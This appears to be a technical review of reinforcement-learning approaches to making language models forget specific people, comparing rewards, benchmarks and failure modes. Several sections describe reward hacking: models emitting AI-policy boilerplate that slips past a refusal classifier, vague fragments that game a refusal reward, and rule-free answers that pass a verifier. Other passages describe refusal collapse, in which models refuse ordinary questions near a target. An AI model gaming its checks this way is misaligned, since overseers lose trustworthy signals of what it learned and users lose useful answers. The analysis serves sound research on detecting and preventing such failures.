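and the limit becomes $\sqrt{6.4} \approx 2.5$. A score between 0 and 1 can never change by more than 1, so this limit is useless. The same is true for any answer of 40 tokens or more. A multiple-choice test with one-token answers would escape this problem, provided that the divergence on those questions was also 0.05.

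PURGE's rewards support the per-token reading. The inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1 on any set of prompts, including PURGE's own reward on its training questions. If the divergence for complete answers was only 0.05, the average reward could have risen by at most 0.158. But Zaradoukas and colleagues describe rewards that start low for most targets and climb steadily, which suggests a larger rise. An increase from 0.25 to 0.90, for example, would require a divergence of at least $2 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.85$. The model can't forget substantially on the training questions if its divergence on them is very small.

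#### Which prompts, and which reference model

The logged divergence presumably comes from PURGE's training questions about the target, but the theorem requires the divergence on retained prompts. Either could be larger. Training might change answers about King a lot without changing answers about Rowling, or a small shift on the training questions might accompany a larger one on retained prompts.

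If the program replaced the reference model at the start of each pass, as in the published algorithm, the logged divergence covers only one pass. Total variation distances can add up across passes, so if each pass had a limit of 0.158, the combined limit would exceed 1 after seven passes. This objection doesn't apply if the reference was frozen, as the follow-up describes.

Zaradoukas and colleagues report that their results satisfy the theorem because none of PURGE's utility scores fell by more than 0.158. But none of the five comparison methods' scores fell by more than that either. The largest drop on the accuracy tests was DPO's, 0.127 on trivia. The check therefore can't show that PURGE's KL penalty preserved utility.

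The logged divergence may still be a useful warning. Zaradoukas and colleagues observed that it spiked for a few targets, and that the models trained to forget those targets performed worse than the rest. To get a limit that applies, a developer could generate complete answers to retained prompts with the unlearned model, then sum the differences between its log-probabilities and the original model's over each answer.

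### RULE and Pareto optimality

Models forget much more with RULE than with PURGE, although the two papers use different models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B on a scale of 0 to 100. Reinforce++ is an alternative to GRPO that compares rewards across a whole batch of prompts. Naturalness is the average of the scores a language model gives to answers about the target for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness.

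| | All forget probes (lower is better) | Adversarial only (lower is better) | Neighbor knowledge (higher is better) | Naturalness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 68.8 | 69.7 | 81.4 | 27.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 35.3 | 75.1 | 34.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty on neighbor data | 45.4 | 43.2 | 77.6 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 42.2 | 76.5 | 30.5 |
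| SimNPO with retain loss | 47.0 | 50.7 | 79.5 | 31.0 |
| RULE, first stage only | 57.1 | 51.2 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| RULE with PPO | 27.4 | 36.0 | 73.9 | 86.0 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 38.3 | 73.7 | 89.1 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 35.0 | 64.2 | 81.6 |

Compared with SimNPO, RULE with GRPO gains 12.4 points of forgetting and loses 2.8 points of neighbor knowledge, a trade many developers would accept. Replacing GRPO with Reinforce++ gains another 5.1 points of forgetting but loses 9.5 points of neighbor knowledge, which is much less attractive. PPO and GRPO are nearly tied, so comparing answers within a group doesn't seem essential to RULE's success.

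RULE's lead in forgetting comes from questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences, the formats it trained on. On questions, RULE with GRPO scored 16.8 and NPO scored 39.0 (lower is better). On adversarial probes, NPO did slightly better than RULE with GRPO, and RULE with Reinforce++ beat NPO by only 0.3 points. The refusals apparently transfer less well to prompts that disguise the question.

The paper's title claims "forget-retain Pareto optimality". A method is Pareto-optimal within a group if no other method does at least as well on both measures and better on one. By these averages, RULE with PPO is Pareto-optimal, but RULE with GRPO narrowly misses because the PPO version is slightly better on both measures. Six of the nine comparison methods are also Pareto-optimal. So are the original model, which keeps the most neighbor knowledge, and the damaged model trained without a proper boundary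 set, which has the lowest forget score. Pareto optimality is therefore easy to achieve when a paper compares a dozen methods on two measures.

Zhang and colleagues also support the claim by plotting forgetting against retention at many points in training, discarding every point with a retention score below a threshold, and measuring the area under each method's best points. RULE has the largest area at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.7. This is better evidence because it compares whole training runs instead of single endpoints. But the highest threshold is slightly below the comparison methods' final scores. All nine ended with neighbor scores of at least 75.1, while all three versions of RULE ended below 74. A developer who required a score of 75 would need to know how much RULE had forgotten at an earlier step.

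In their area analysis, Zhang and colleagues report that the areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO drop to zero once the threshold reaches 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where both methods retain more than 0.75. Different training runs might explain the discrepancy. Each method might also have had only one point left at that threshold, and a single point has zero area however good it is.

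The paper also reports a second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, but the scores for the original model and every comparison method are identical to those for Llama 3, which is almost certainly a mistake. The result for RULE with GRPO is new. Its forget score of 33.9 and neighbor score of 68.9 are both worse than on Llama 3.

RULE did well on general ability. Reasoning rose from 41.0 to 41.7, and truthfulness rose from 36.4 to 50.5. Zhang and colleagues see the gain in truthfulness as a sign that the model became more honest about its limits. Training on "I don't know" could instead have made it favor cautious options in general. Zhang and colleagues don't report MMLU, the test on which PURGE lost the most accuracy relative to other methods.

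The naturalness marks are closer to the third kind of utility, but they mostly measure the quality of refusals. The original model got only 26.4 for helpfulness because the grader's instructions treat revealing information about King as unhelpful. RULE answered a question about where King's family settled with "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" and got full marks for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. Someone writing an essay on horror fiction probably wouldn't find that reply helpful.

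RULE does best on MUSE-Books, a benchmark in which the model must forget the Harry Potter series. With Llama 2 7B, RULE cut verbatim recall of the books from 58.4 to 0 and the score on questions about them from 63.9 to 0.9, while utility on retained material went from 55.2 to 55.6. RULE used 2.9% of the forget and retain data. Some versions of NPO and SimNPO had higher utility, up to 67.3, but scored at least 23.4 on questions about the books. Among the comparison methods that got this score below 20, the best utility was 40.5. These results support the claim of a better trade-off much more clearly than the RWKU results do.

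### Ten requests in a row

A developer of a deployed model would receive unlearning requests one after another, and each round would start from the model left by the previous one. *Harmonizing Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning with Reward-Based Sampling* simulated this with ten requests of 40 TOFU questions each, using Qwen3 4B. Its utility score covers questions about retained fictitious authors, real authors and world facts. Its forgetting score is one minus the same kind of score on the forget set. Both range from 0 to 1 and combine word overlap, variety of wording, similarity of meaning and factual consistency with the reference answer.

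NPO's forgetting score was 0.99 by the tenth request, but its utility had fallen to 0.11. Gradient ascent ended with similar scores. With plain GRPO, utility fell only from 0.72 after the first request to 0.56 after the tenth, but the forgetting score never exceeded 0.52. This GRPO had no KL penalty, boundary prompts or retain loss, so its higher utility must come from the updates themselves. One plausible reason is that the updates stop when all the answers to a question score alike, which limits both the loss of utility and the forgetting.

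SRRS combines GRPO with gradient ascent. For each request, the model answers all 40 questions, and a program scores each answer higher the less it resembles the original. SRRS applies gradient ascent to the 20 questions with the lowest scores, where the model still leaks the most, and GRPO to the other 20. It then repeats the cycle once with fresh answers.

After ten requests, SRRS had a utility of 0.57 and a forgetting score of 0.77. The standard deviations across three random seeds were about 0.01, so its lead over plain GRPO in forgetting is unlikely to be chance. SRRS also retained more utility than NPO at a similar level of forgetting. Its utility was 0.64 after five requests, with a forgetting score of 0.48, whereas NPO's utility was 0.55 after only one request, with a forgetting score of 0.44.

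The share of questions that go to gradient ascent controls the trade-off. Raising it from 50% to 70% increased the forgetting score only from 0.77 to 0.80 but lowered utility from 0.57 to 0.46. At 30%, the forgetting score was 0.56, and utility was no better than at 50%.

SRRS still lost about a quarter of its utility between the first request and the tenth, falling from 0.75 to 0.57. Its researchers didn't test longer sequences, but losses at that rate would be too large for a developer who expected hundreds of requests. Some of the rise in the forgetting score may reflect general damage, because a model that answers everything badly also gets a high forgetting score, as happened with gradient ascent.

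The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Here the training data included chains of reasoning, so the model had to forget facts in the reasoning as well as in the answers. Gradient ascent reduced utility to zero by the fourth request. Plain GRPO finished with a utility of 0.47 and a forgetting score of 0.59, compared with 0.53 and 0.75 for SRRS.

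## Answers that earn the reward without being what was wanted

A model that answers everything badly can get a high forgetting score, as happened with gradient ascent over ten requests. Reinforcement learning has a related problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It makes high-scoring answers more common even when they aren't what the developer wanted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, describes the signature of reward hacking as a reward that rises while performance on the intended task falls.

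To diagnose reward hacking, a developer has to state the goal separately from the reward. If the developer rewards refusals to questions about Karl Marx and the model learns to refuse them all, the model is doing what the developer asked, even if refusal was a poor goal. But suppose the developer wanted useful answers about economic history, and rewarded any answer that avoided a list of words connected with Marx. A model that refuses every question would then be reward hacking, because it would earn the full reward without giving any useful answers.

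*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. In a verifier failure, the program or judge that checks the answers gives credit for something an answer doesn't do. In a design limitation, the checker works correctly but its criteria leave out something important. The refusals about Marx come from a design limitation. They do avoid the listed words, so a more accurate word search wouldn't help.

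Balbastre and colleagues found both problems in unlearning. Their stated goal is for the model to give a broad-topic answer whenever a question about the target allows one. They trained models with four rewards and then examined the models' answers.

### One training setup with four rewards

The study uses Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The ten targets are three entertainers (Bruce Lee, Jennifer Lopez and Marlon Brando), two philosophers (Confucius and Karl Marx), the novelist Tom Clancy, the painter Vincent van Gogh, the tennis player Serena Williams, the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller and the former British prime minister Tony Blair. Balbastre and colleagues chose them from people with enough questions in RWKU before comparing any rewards. They aimed for variety because singers dominated the top of the ranking.

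Phi-3 Mini wrote the training questions, originally for RWKU's refusal tuning. Balbastre and colleagues set aside a fifth of them, 60 per target, to test the finished models. GRPO ran for up to 150 steps with eight completions per question. The KL penalty's weight was 0.04, 40 times PURGE's default. Training used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model and leaves the original weights fixed. Jin and colleagues found that LoRA usually removes less of the target knowledge than full training but does less damage to neighbor knowledge, so the results may differ for a developer who updates every parameter.

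Half of the 320 runs are cold starts, which begin from the original model, and many of those at the larger sizes never started learning. The other half are warm starts, in which the model first trains on examples of broad-topic answers until more than 10% of its sampled answers earn the full reward from the rubric, one of the four rewards. This gives the rubric an advantage, because the warm-up examples are exactly the kind of answer it rewards. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't show that the rubric is better from a neutral starting point.

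The word-list reward, $F$, is PURGE's binary reward, computed with PURGE's own lists. It is 1 if a completion contains no listed entry and 0 otherwise.

The anti-refusal reward adds pressure to say something. It uses a refusal classifier from garak, a toolkit for testing the security of language models. If $P$ is the classifier's probability that a completion is a refusal, the reward is

$$0.4F + 0.6(1-P)F.$$

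A response that contains any listed word gets a reward of 0. If it contains none, it gets about 0.4 if the classifier labels it a refusal and about 1 otherwise.

Refusing earns a reward of only 0.4, but training can still reinforce it because GRPO compares answers only within a group. If six of eight answers leak and the other two refuse, the rewards are 0 and 0.4, and the refusals get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had earned 1. If a useful answer that doesn't leak replaces one refusal, the rewards are 1, 0.4 and six zeros, and the advantages are +2.44, +0.67 and −0.52, so training still reinforces the remaining refusal. It discourages refusals only when the group's average reward exceeds 0.4. If the group has one refusal and the other answers are either useful or leaking, that takes at least three useful answers. If nothing leaks, one useful answer among seven refusals is enough,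 so refusals lose their advantage as leaks become rare. This fits what Balbastre and colleagues saw in the smaller models, whose answers became shorter early in training and longer again later.

The refusal reward is $P$ itself, so it encourages the behavior that the anti-refusal reward discourages. Balbastre and colleagues included it for contrast, not to get useful answers.

The rubric reward first gives 0 to anything that the garak classifier marks as a refusal. It sends the remaining completions to a judge, GPT-5.4-nano, which answers five yes-or-no questions. A program then works down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

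| Finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reveals information specific to the target | 0 |
| Is organized around the target | 0.1 |
| Is evasive or garbled, but contains something useful | 0.2 |
| Is evasive or garbled, and not useful | 0 |
| Contains no useful information | 0.4 |
| Is useful, but not about the surrounding subject | 0.6 |
| Is a useful broad-topic answer | 1 |

The order matters because a useful answer that leaks still gets 0. The judge is instructed to count anything that helps answer the question about the target as leakage, even if it contains no names, and to mark leakage when in doubt.

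After training, each model answered its 60 held-out questions once. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave every answer six independent yes-or-no labels for lexical leakage, semantic leakage, helpfulness on the exact question, helpfulness on the broad topic, refusal or avoidance, and switching languages. Using a different judge with different instructions makes the audit less likely to repeat the training reward's mistakes, but both judges come from OpenAI, so they may still make some of the same ones.

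During this audit, the models always chose the most likely next token. This makes the results repeatable but can miss leaks that appear only under repeated sampling. *Leak@k* (2025) addresses this problem.

### What each reward taught the models

The table shows the warm-start results. Each number is the median across the ten targets of the percentage of answers with that label.

| Reward and label | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
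|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list: helpful on broad topic | 5.8 | 1.7 | 60.0 | 95.8 |
| Word list: semantic leakage | 2.5 | 0.8 | 32.5 | 50.0 |
| Word list: refusal or avoidance | 98.3 | 99.2 | 73.3 | 18.3 |
| Anti-refusal: helpful on broad topic | 90.8 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| Anti-refusal: semantic leakage | 57.5 | 30.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| Anti-refusal: refusal or avoidance | 20.0 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |
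| Rubric: helpful on broad topic | 98.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Rubric: semantic leakage | 0.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Rubric: refusal or avoidance | 70.8 | 60.8 | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| Refusal: helpful on broad topic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Refusal: semantic leakage | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Refusal: refusal or avoidance | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |

The original models leaked in nearly every answer. The warm-up alone left leakage at 55% in the smallest model and about 98% in the largest, so most of the reduction came from GRPO.

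With the word list, the two smaller models show refusal collapse: they refuse or evade nearly every question near the target. Their answers leak almost nothing but also contain almost nothing useful. Refusing makes it easy to avoid the listed words because short answers have fewer chances to include one. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing a listed word, a one-sentence refusal would earn the reward 90% of the time, while a five-sentence answer would earn it only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. Balbastre and colleagues weighted every token in a batch equally, so the collapse can't be caused by the extra weight that GRPO's original formula gives each token of a short answer.

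A few targets did not collapse even in the smallest model, where the lower quartile across targets was 50% refusal or avoidance. The larger models may have collapsed less because they had fewer refusals to reinforce. After the warm-up, the audit found refusal or avoidance in 40% of answers from the 0.5B model and in none from the 7B model. But starting rates can't fully explain the difference, since the 1.5B and 3B models started at 10% and 8% and ended at 99% and 73%.

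At 7B the word list produced the opposite failure. The model talked freely and leaked in half of its answers. Some of these leaks probably used words that aren't on the list, which the reward doesn't penalize. Others may be answers that training hadn't changed yet, since 35% of the answers still named the target or a recognizable variant. A listed word that still appears after training suggests incomplete training rather than reward hacking, so the 50% leak rate combines two problems.

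The anti-refusal reward fixed refusal collapse in the small models but brought back leakage. At 0.5B, refusal or avoidance fell from 98% with the word-list reward to 20% with the anti-refusal reward, while leakage rose from 2.5% to 57.5%. One would expect this, because the anti-refusal reward encourages the model to say more but still checks only for listed words.

The refusal reward mostly produced refusals, as intended. It was not designed to produce broad-topic answers, so someone who wanted those would consider these models failures.

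Only the rubric combined broad-topic helpfulness with low leakage at every size. With 60 questions per target, 1.7% leakage means one leaked answer. Leakage was consistently low across targets, with an upper quartile that never exceeded 6.2%. Each combination of target, size and reward had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with the random seed. But luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.7% and 45% at 3B across ten targets.

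The rubric runs produced longer answers and so took more compute, about 32 GPU-hours in total, compared with 21 for the word list and 14 for the refusal reward.

### Why a broad answer can count as avoidance

The rubric models score 61% to 83% on refusal-or-avoidance, a label that covers refusal, claims of ignorance, avoiding the topic and generic talk about AI policy. These scores would indicate a serious failure if the label meant only refusal. But a model that answers a question about Bruce Lee with general remarks about martial arts avoids the topic of Bruce Lee, which is what the rubric rewards.

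The numbers show that many answers must have both labels. If a target had the 3B medians of 98.3% for broad-topic helpfulness and 82.5% for refusal or avoidance, at least

$$98.3 + 82.5 - 100 = 80.8\%$$

of the answers would have both. The medians may come from different targets, but the lower quartiles are high as well, at 96.7% and 76.2%, so a large overlap must be common. A bare "I can't answer that" contains nothing useful about the broad topic, so most of these answers can't be bare refusals.

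An answer such as "I can't discuss Bruce Lee, but here is some background on martial arts" could receive the same two labels as a silent change of subject. The difference matters to users because only the first answer lets them know that something is missing. Separate labels for open refusal, claimed ignorance and changing the subject would show which one the model learned.

The result is clearer for the audit's label for helpfulness on the exact question, which the rubric models earned on only 0.8% to 2.5% of answers. A low rate was hard to avoid because most of the questions ask about the target's own work or life, but users still got useful text that almost never answered their question.

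The broad-topic label is meant for answers that give useful information without relying on facts specific to the target, yet the original models earned it on about 96% of answers while leaking on nearly all of them. The judge apparently applies the label to any answer with useful general content, even if the answer also leaks. A high broad-topic score is therefore good evidence only when leakage is low, as it is for the rubric models but not for the 7B word-list model.

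### Three answers that scored well

Balbastre and colleagues print three completions that earned high rewards for different reasons.

The first answer comes from a 1.5B model trained to forget Karl Marx with the anti-refusal reward, from a cold start. The question is how the Industrial Revolution shaped Marx's views on capitalism and his theory of historical materialism. The model apologizes and says that as an AI it must follow its creators' guidelines, including an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security". It adds that discussing specific individuals or historical events could be controversial, and offers to help with something else.

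Any reader would recognize this as a refusal, but the garak classifier didn't. The answer contains no listed words, so $F = 1$. If the classifier put the probability of refusal at 0.05, the reward would be

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.97.$$

A refusal that the classifier recognized with a probability of 0.95 would earn a reward of only 0.43, so training favored refusals in a style that the classifier does not detect. This is a verifier failure, because the formula penalizes refusals but the classifier missed one. The independent audit labelled such answers as refusal or avoidance.

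The rubric reward would probably have caught this answer. It uses the same classifier, so the answer would have reached the judge, but the judge's instructions list "policy or AI boilerplate" as evasive, and an evasive answer with nothing useful in it gets 0. With two different checks for refusals, a mistake in one is less likely to let an answer earn the full reward.

The second completion comes from a 7B model trained with the refusal reward to forget Marlon Brando, after a warm start. The prompt is a question about how Brando's method acting influenced the film industry and a request for examples from his performances. The entire reply is "This method is transformative."

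The classifier scored the reply as a refusal, even though the model neither declines to answer nor admits ignorance. So reward hacking is possible even when the developer wants refusals. Some of the other 7B targets produced similar fragments. These may also be included in the audit's 95% score for refusal or avoidance, because a vague reply can count as avoiding the topic.

GRPO's scaling may help explain how such fragments spread. After the warm-up, the 7B model rarely refused, so many groups probably contained no real refusal. Suppose that seven answers have a refusal probability of 0.00 and a vague fragment has 0.01. Balbastre and colleagues round the probability to two decimals so that smaller differences don't count, but a difference of 0.01 still does. The fragment's advantage is about +2.57, almost as large as if it had been a perfect refusal. A small difference in the classifier's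 scores can therefore have a large effect on training.

The third completion comes from a 7B model trained with the rubric reward to forget Bruce Lee, again after a warm start. The question asks which martial art Lee created and how he influenced entertainment. The model writes about martial arts in general, taekwondo, fitness and action films, without mentioning Lee or his style. The completion received the full reward of 1.

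The answer avoids the protected facts, as intended, but it isn't good. Its list of karate films repeats *The Karate Kid* and includes *The Last Samurai*, which is about swordsmen. The text stops mid-sentence, probably because it reached the 256-token limit. None of the rubric's five criteria covers whether the answer is true or complete, so the judge could apply them all correctly and still award full marks. This failure is much milder than the other two, but a developer who sees only an average reward near 1 wouldn't see the errors.

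### Why RWKU's scores look so similar

The table compares the change in RWKU's overall forget score with the semantic leakage that the audit found. A more negative change means better forgetting according to RWKU. All the models had a warm start, and each number is a median across the ten targets.

| Reward | 3B: forget change | 3B: leakage | 7B: forget change | 7B: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
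| Word list | −0.316 | 32.5% | −0.164 | 50.0% |
| Anti-refusal | −0.217 | 45.0% | −0.194 | 36.7% |
| Rubric | −0.218 | 1.7% | −0.136 | 1.7% |
| Refusal | −0.261 | 0.0% | −0.036 | 6.7% |

At 3B, the forget score improved under all four rewards. It improved by practically the same amount for the anti-refusal and rubric models, although the anti-refusal model leaked in 45% of its audited answers and the rubric model in 1.7%. A developer who looked only at RWKU would have no reason to prefer the rubric.

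The main reason is that RWKU's score measures only how much of the reference answer appears in the reply. Suppose the probe question is which martial art Bruce Lee founded, and the reference answer is "Jeet Kune Do". "I don't know", a paragraph about AI policy, and "Martial arts combine physical training with cultural tradition" would all score 0, which counts as perfect forgetting.

Other studies have found similar problems with word overlap. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) found that ROUGE-L scores agreed poorly with human judgments on 360 queries, while a language-model judge's ratings agreed almost perfectly. Replacing ROUGE-L with the judge changed the ranking of methods on RWKU. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example in which an NPO-trained model's ROUGE-L score fell from 1.00 to 0.20 although its answer still contained the private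 information. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adds that ROUGE can give credit to generic or repetitive text that happens to share words with the reference.

A more accurate judge would solve only part of the problem. Singh and colleagues' judge checks whether a reply answers the question correctly, so it would catch a correct answer worded differently. But it would mark a refusal, a policy statement and a broad-topic answer as equally incorrect. To distinguish them, the evaluation has to record what the reply does instead of answering.

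In the 7B results, the two rewards with the most leakage in the audit have the best forget scores, and the refusal reward has by far the worst, even though its models refused or avoided 95% of the audit questions. Word overlap can't explain this, since refusals should score near 0. The likely reason is that the two tests use different prompts. The audit uses long, open questions from the same source as the training questions. RWKU's probes include fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial prompts, and a model that learned to refuse long questions may still fill in a blank. Jin and colleagues saw this pattern with refusal tuning.

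A leakage of 1.7% shows that the rubric model rarely leaks when it answers open questions about the target, but it does not show that the model would do the same in every format, so the audit isn't simply a corrected RWKU score. The exact order of the forget scores at 7B is also uncertain, because there are only ten targets and the ranges overlap widely.

RWKU's neighbor score adds information that the audit lacks. At 3B, it fell by 0.100 with the rubric, 0.129 with the refusal reward, and 0.057 with the anti-refusal reward. None of the four rewards includes boundary prompts, so none discourages the model from also giving vague answers about other people.

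The rubric models also had the lowest trivia scores of the four at every size. At 7B, they scored 0.328, compared with 0.478 for the refusal reward and 0.428 after the warm-up alone. They may have lost some factual knowledge, but the trivia test uses an F1 score, which penalizes extra words around a correct answer. Since the rubric encourages long answers and the refusal reward encourages short ones, some of the gap may come from answer length.

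### Reward hacking with other judges and checkers

Experiments on other tasks suggest that these failures don't come from the unusual task of unlearning. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions, comparing training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. A panel of three leading models then judged the answers against the same criteria.

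At regular points in training, they took every criterion that the training judge newly credited the model with satisfying. Their main measure was the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

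Most of the mistakes were simply too lenient. The judge accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited a claim that was only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't the required point. The mix of mistakes was almost the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many. For a forgetting reward, the most dangerous mistake is to overlook a leak, so telling the judge to mark leakage when in doubt, as Balbastre and colleagues did, seems a sensible precaution.

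A stronger judge didn't solve the design problem. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a separate panel of judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to errors or other things it should avoid.

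Balbastre and colleagues' rubric differs in that it counts an answer's usefulness only if the answer passes the leakage check. But it also lacks a strong check for factual errors, and the Bruce Lee answer has the kind of flaw you would expect as a result.

Reward hacking also occurs when a program checks answers by exact rules. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed the direction of each train by name, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". A program that checks only whether the directions are correct accepts this list, although the list contains no rule.

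To detect the trick, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and check the same answer again. A rule about red cars still passes, but a list of the old names fails. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 Nano gave 368 answers that passed the first check but failed the second. Models without this kind of reinforcement learning gave none, though the researchers had to presume how closed models were trained.

Their training experiment is better evidence of the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. When the checker accepted lists, a gap between the reward and the score after renaming opened around step 250 and reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward used renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero.

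Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning causes such behavior. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training is robust to a checker's mistakes, and any hacking comes from the original model. In the other, training amplifies the hacking. The accounts are partly compatible in unlearning. Qwen probably learned to write policy statements long before anyone trained it to forget Marx, and the anti-refusal reward then rewarded it for using them to answer questions about him.

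### What countermeasures have achieved

Improving the checker has the best evidence so far. Helff and colleagues almost eliminated the gap in their task by changing the check. Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge and reduced the decline in overall quality, measured on a seven-point scale, from 2.26 to 0.95 points for medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 for science.

Renaming works because a real rule doesn't depend on the trains' names. Forgetting has no exact equivalent, but a developer could try a similar test by showing a judge only the answer and asking it to guess who it is about. If the judge can identify Bruce Lee from a supposedly general answer, the answer probably leaks. This test wouldn't detect refusals, so the developer would still need a separate check for usefulness.

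A developer can also look for loopholes before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by fuzzing the checker, feeding it many varied and deliberately flawed answers to see which ones it accepts. For unlearning, the test set could include policy statements, vague fragments, misspelled names and paraphrased facts. A few dozen policy statements might have revealed the garak classifier's weakness before any model learned to exploit it.

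*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the reward harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step, so a fixed template is less likely to score well every time. All answers to the same question are scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison within a group fair. This suits long rubrics in which each criterion matters a little. It seems riskier for forgetting, because a step without the leakage criterion would reward answers that leak. A developer could avoid this by always keeping that criterion and dropping only others.

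Stopping early can help if the developer knows when to stop. With the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had peaked, so the reward couldn't show when to stop. They propose a signal that doesn't need a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how much less likely the model is to produce the same answers without the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the panel's peak in all four main runs. It can show that progress has stopped, but not which answers are at fault.

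Most other defenses require more checking. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that adding a judge to a rule-based reward makes training use more memory and computation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge, along with an automated system that searches training outputs for signs of hacking.

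Some outside check seems unavoidable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that even the complete record of training may not reveal whether the accepted answers are correct, because the record contains only the checker's verdicts. It proposes obtaining correct labels for some answers during training and using them to adjust the updates. This reduced hacking and increased correctness in contextual bandits, which are simple problems with one decision per round. A developer could do the same for unlearning by having people label a sample of answers for leakage and usefulness during training, whereas Balbastre and colleagues used their audit only after training.

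## When no sampled answer earns the reward

GRPO compares completions to the same prompt, so a model learns nothing if all of its answers get the same score, even when the checker is perfect. The wanted answer has to appear among the completions before training can make it more common. Balbastre and colleagues describe this as a limit of policy support, which here means the answers a model produces often enough to be sampled. This is narrower than the mathematical definition, which covers everything with a nonzero probability and would therefore include almost any text. If a model would give a broad-topic answer about Stephen King once in a million tries, that answer is in practice outside its support.

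### How often a group is active

With a binary reward, let $p$ be the leak rate, the probability that a completion to a given prompt leaks and gets a reward of 0. In a group of $G$ independent completions, all of them leak with probability $p^G$ and none of them leaks with probability $(1-p)^G$. Every advantage is zero in both cases, so the probability that the group is active is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

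| Leak rate | 8 completions | 16 completions | 32 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

A model that leaks 98% of the time gives a clean answer once in 50 tries on average, so in about 85% of its groups of eight, every answer leaks and the group provides no signal. If the model leaks 99.9% of the time, even groups of 32 almost never provide a signal.

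At a leak rate of 99.9%, it takes about 1,000 completions on average to get a clean answer, whatever the group size. Those completions make up 125 groups of eight or about 31 groups of 32, and in either case about one group is active. A larger group does produce a stronger update when it contains a clean answer, because a single clean answer in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight and 5.57 for a group of 32.

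The average leak rate can also make the situation look better than it is. Suppose a model leaks 80% of the time on a tenth of the questions and always leaks on the rest. Its overall leak rate is 98%, but only

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.8^8) \approx 8.3\%$$

of its groups of eight are active, instead of 15%. Groups of 32 raise this only to 10%, because they can't help with questions on which the model always leaks.

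If every group is inactive at the start of training, the model doesn't change. The advantages are zero, and the gradient of the KL penalty is also zero because the model is still identical to its reference. The next batch is therefore sampled from the same model.

When every completion leaks, the graded rewards that Zaradoukas and colleagues tested in the follow-up to PURGE can still provide a signal, but a judge that gives every leak a zero can't.

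### Cold starts at four model sizes

Experiments by Balbastre and colleagues show how quickly support can run out. The table shows the number of cold-start runs that learned, out of ten targets for each combination of reward and model size. A zero means the published results list no such run.

| Reward | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-refusal | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
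| Refusal | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rubric | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To count as having "learned", a run only needs more than 5% of its groups to be active during the first pass over the training questions. The program stops all other runs after that pass. If the reward is binary and every question has the same leak rate, 5% active groups corresponds to a leak rate of about 99.4%.

Meeting this criterion shows that the reward provided some signal, but not that the model improved. The only 3B run that learned with the rubric still leaked in 59 of its 60 audited answers (98.3%). The two 1.5B runs did much better, with medians of 97.5% for broad-topic helpfulness and 3.3% for semantic leakage. These two runs suggest that the rubric can sometimes produce the wanted behavior without a warm-up, although training never got started for the other eight targets.

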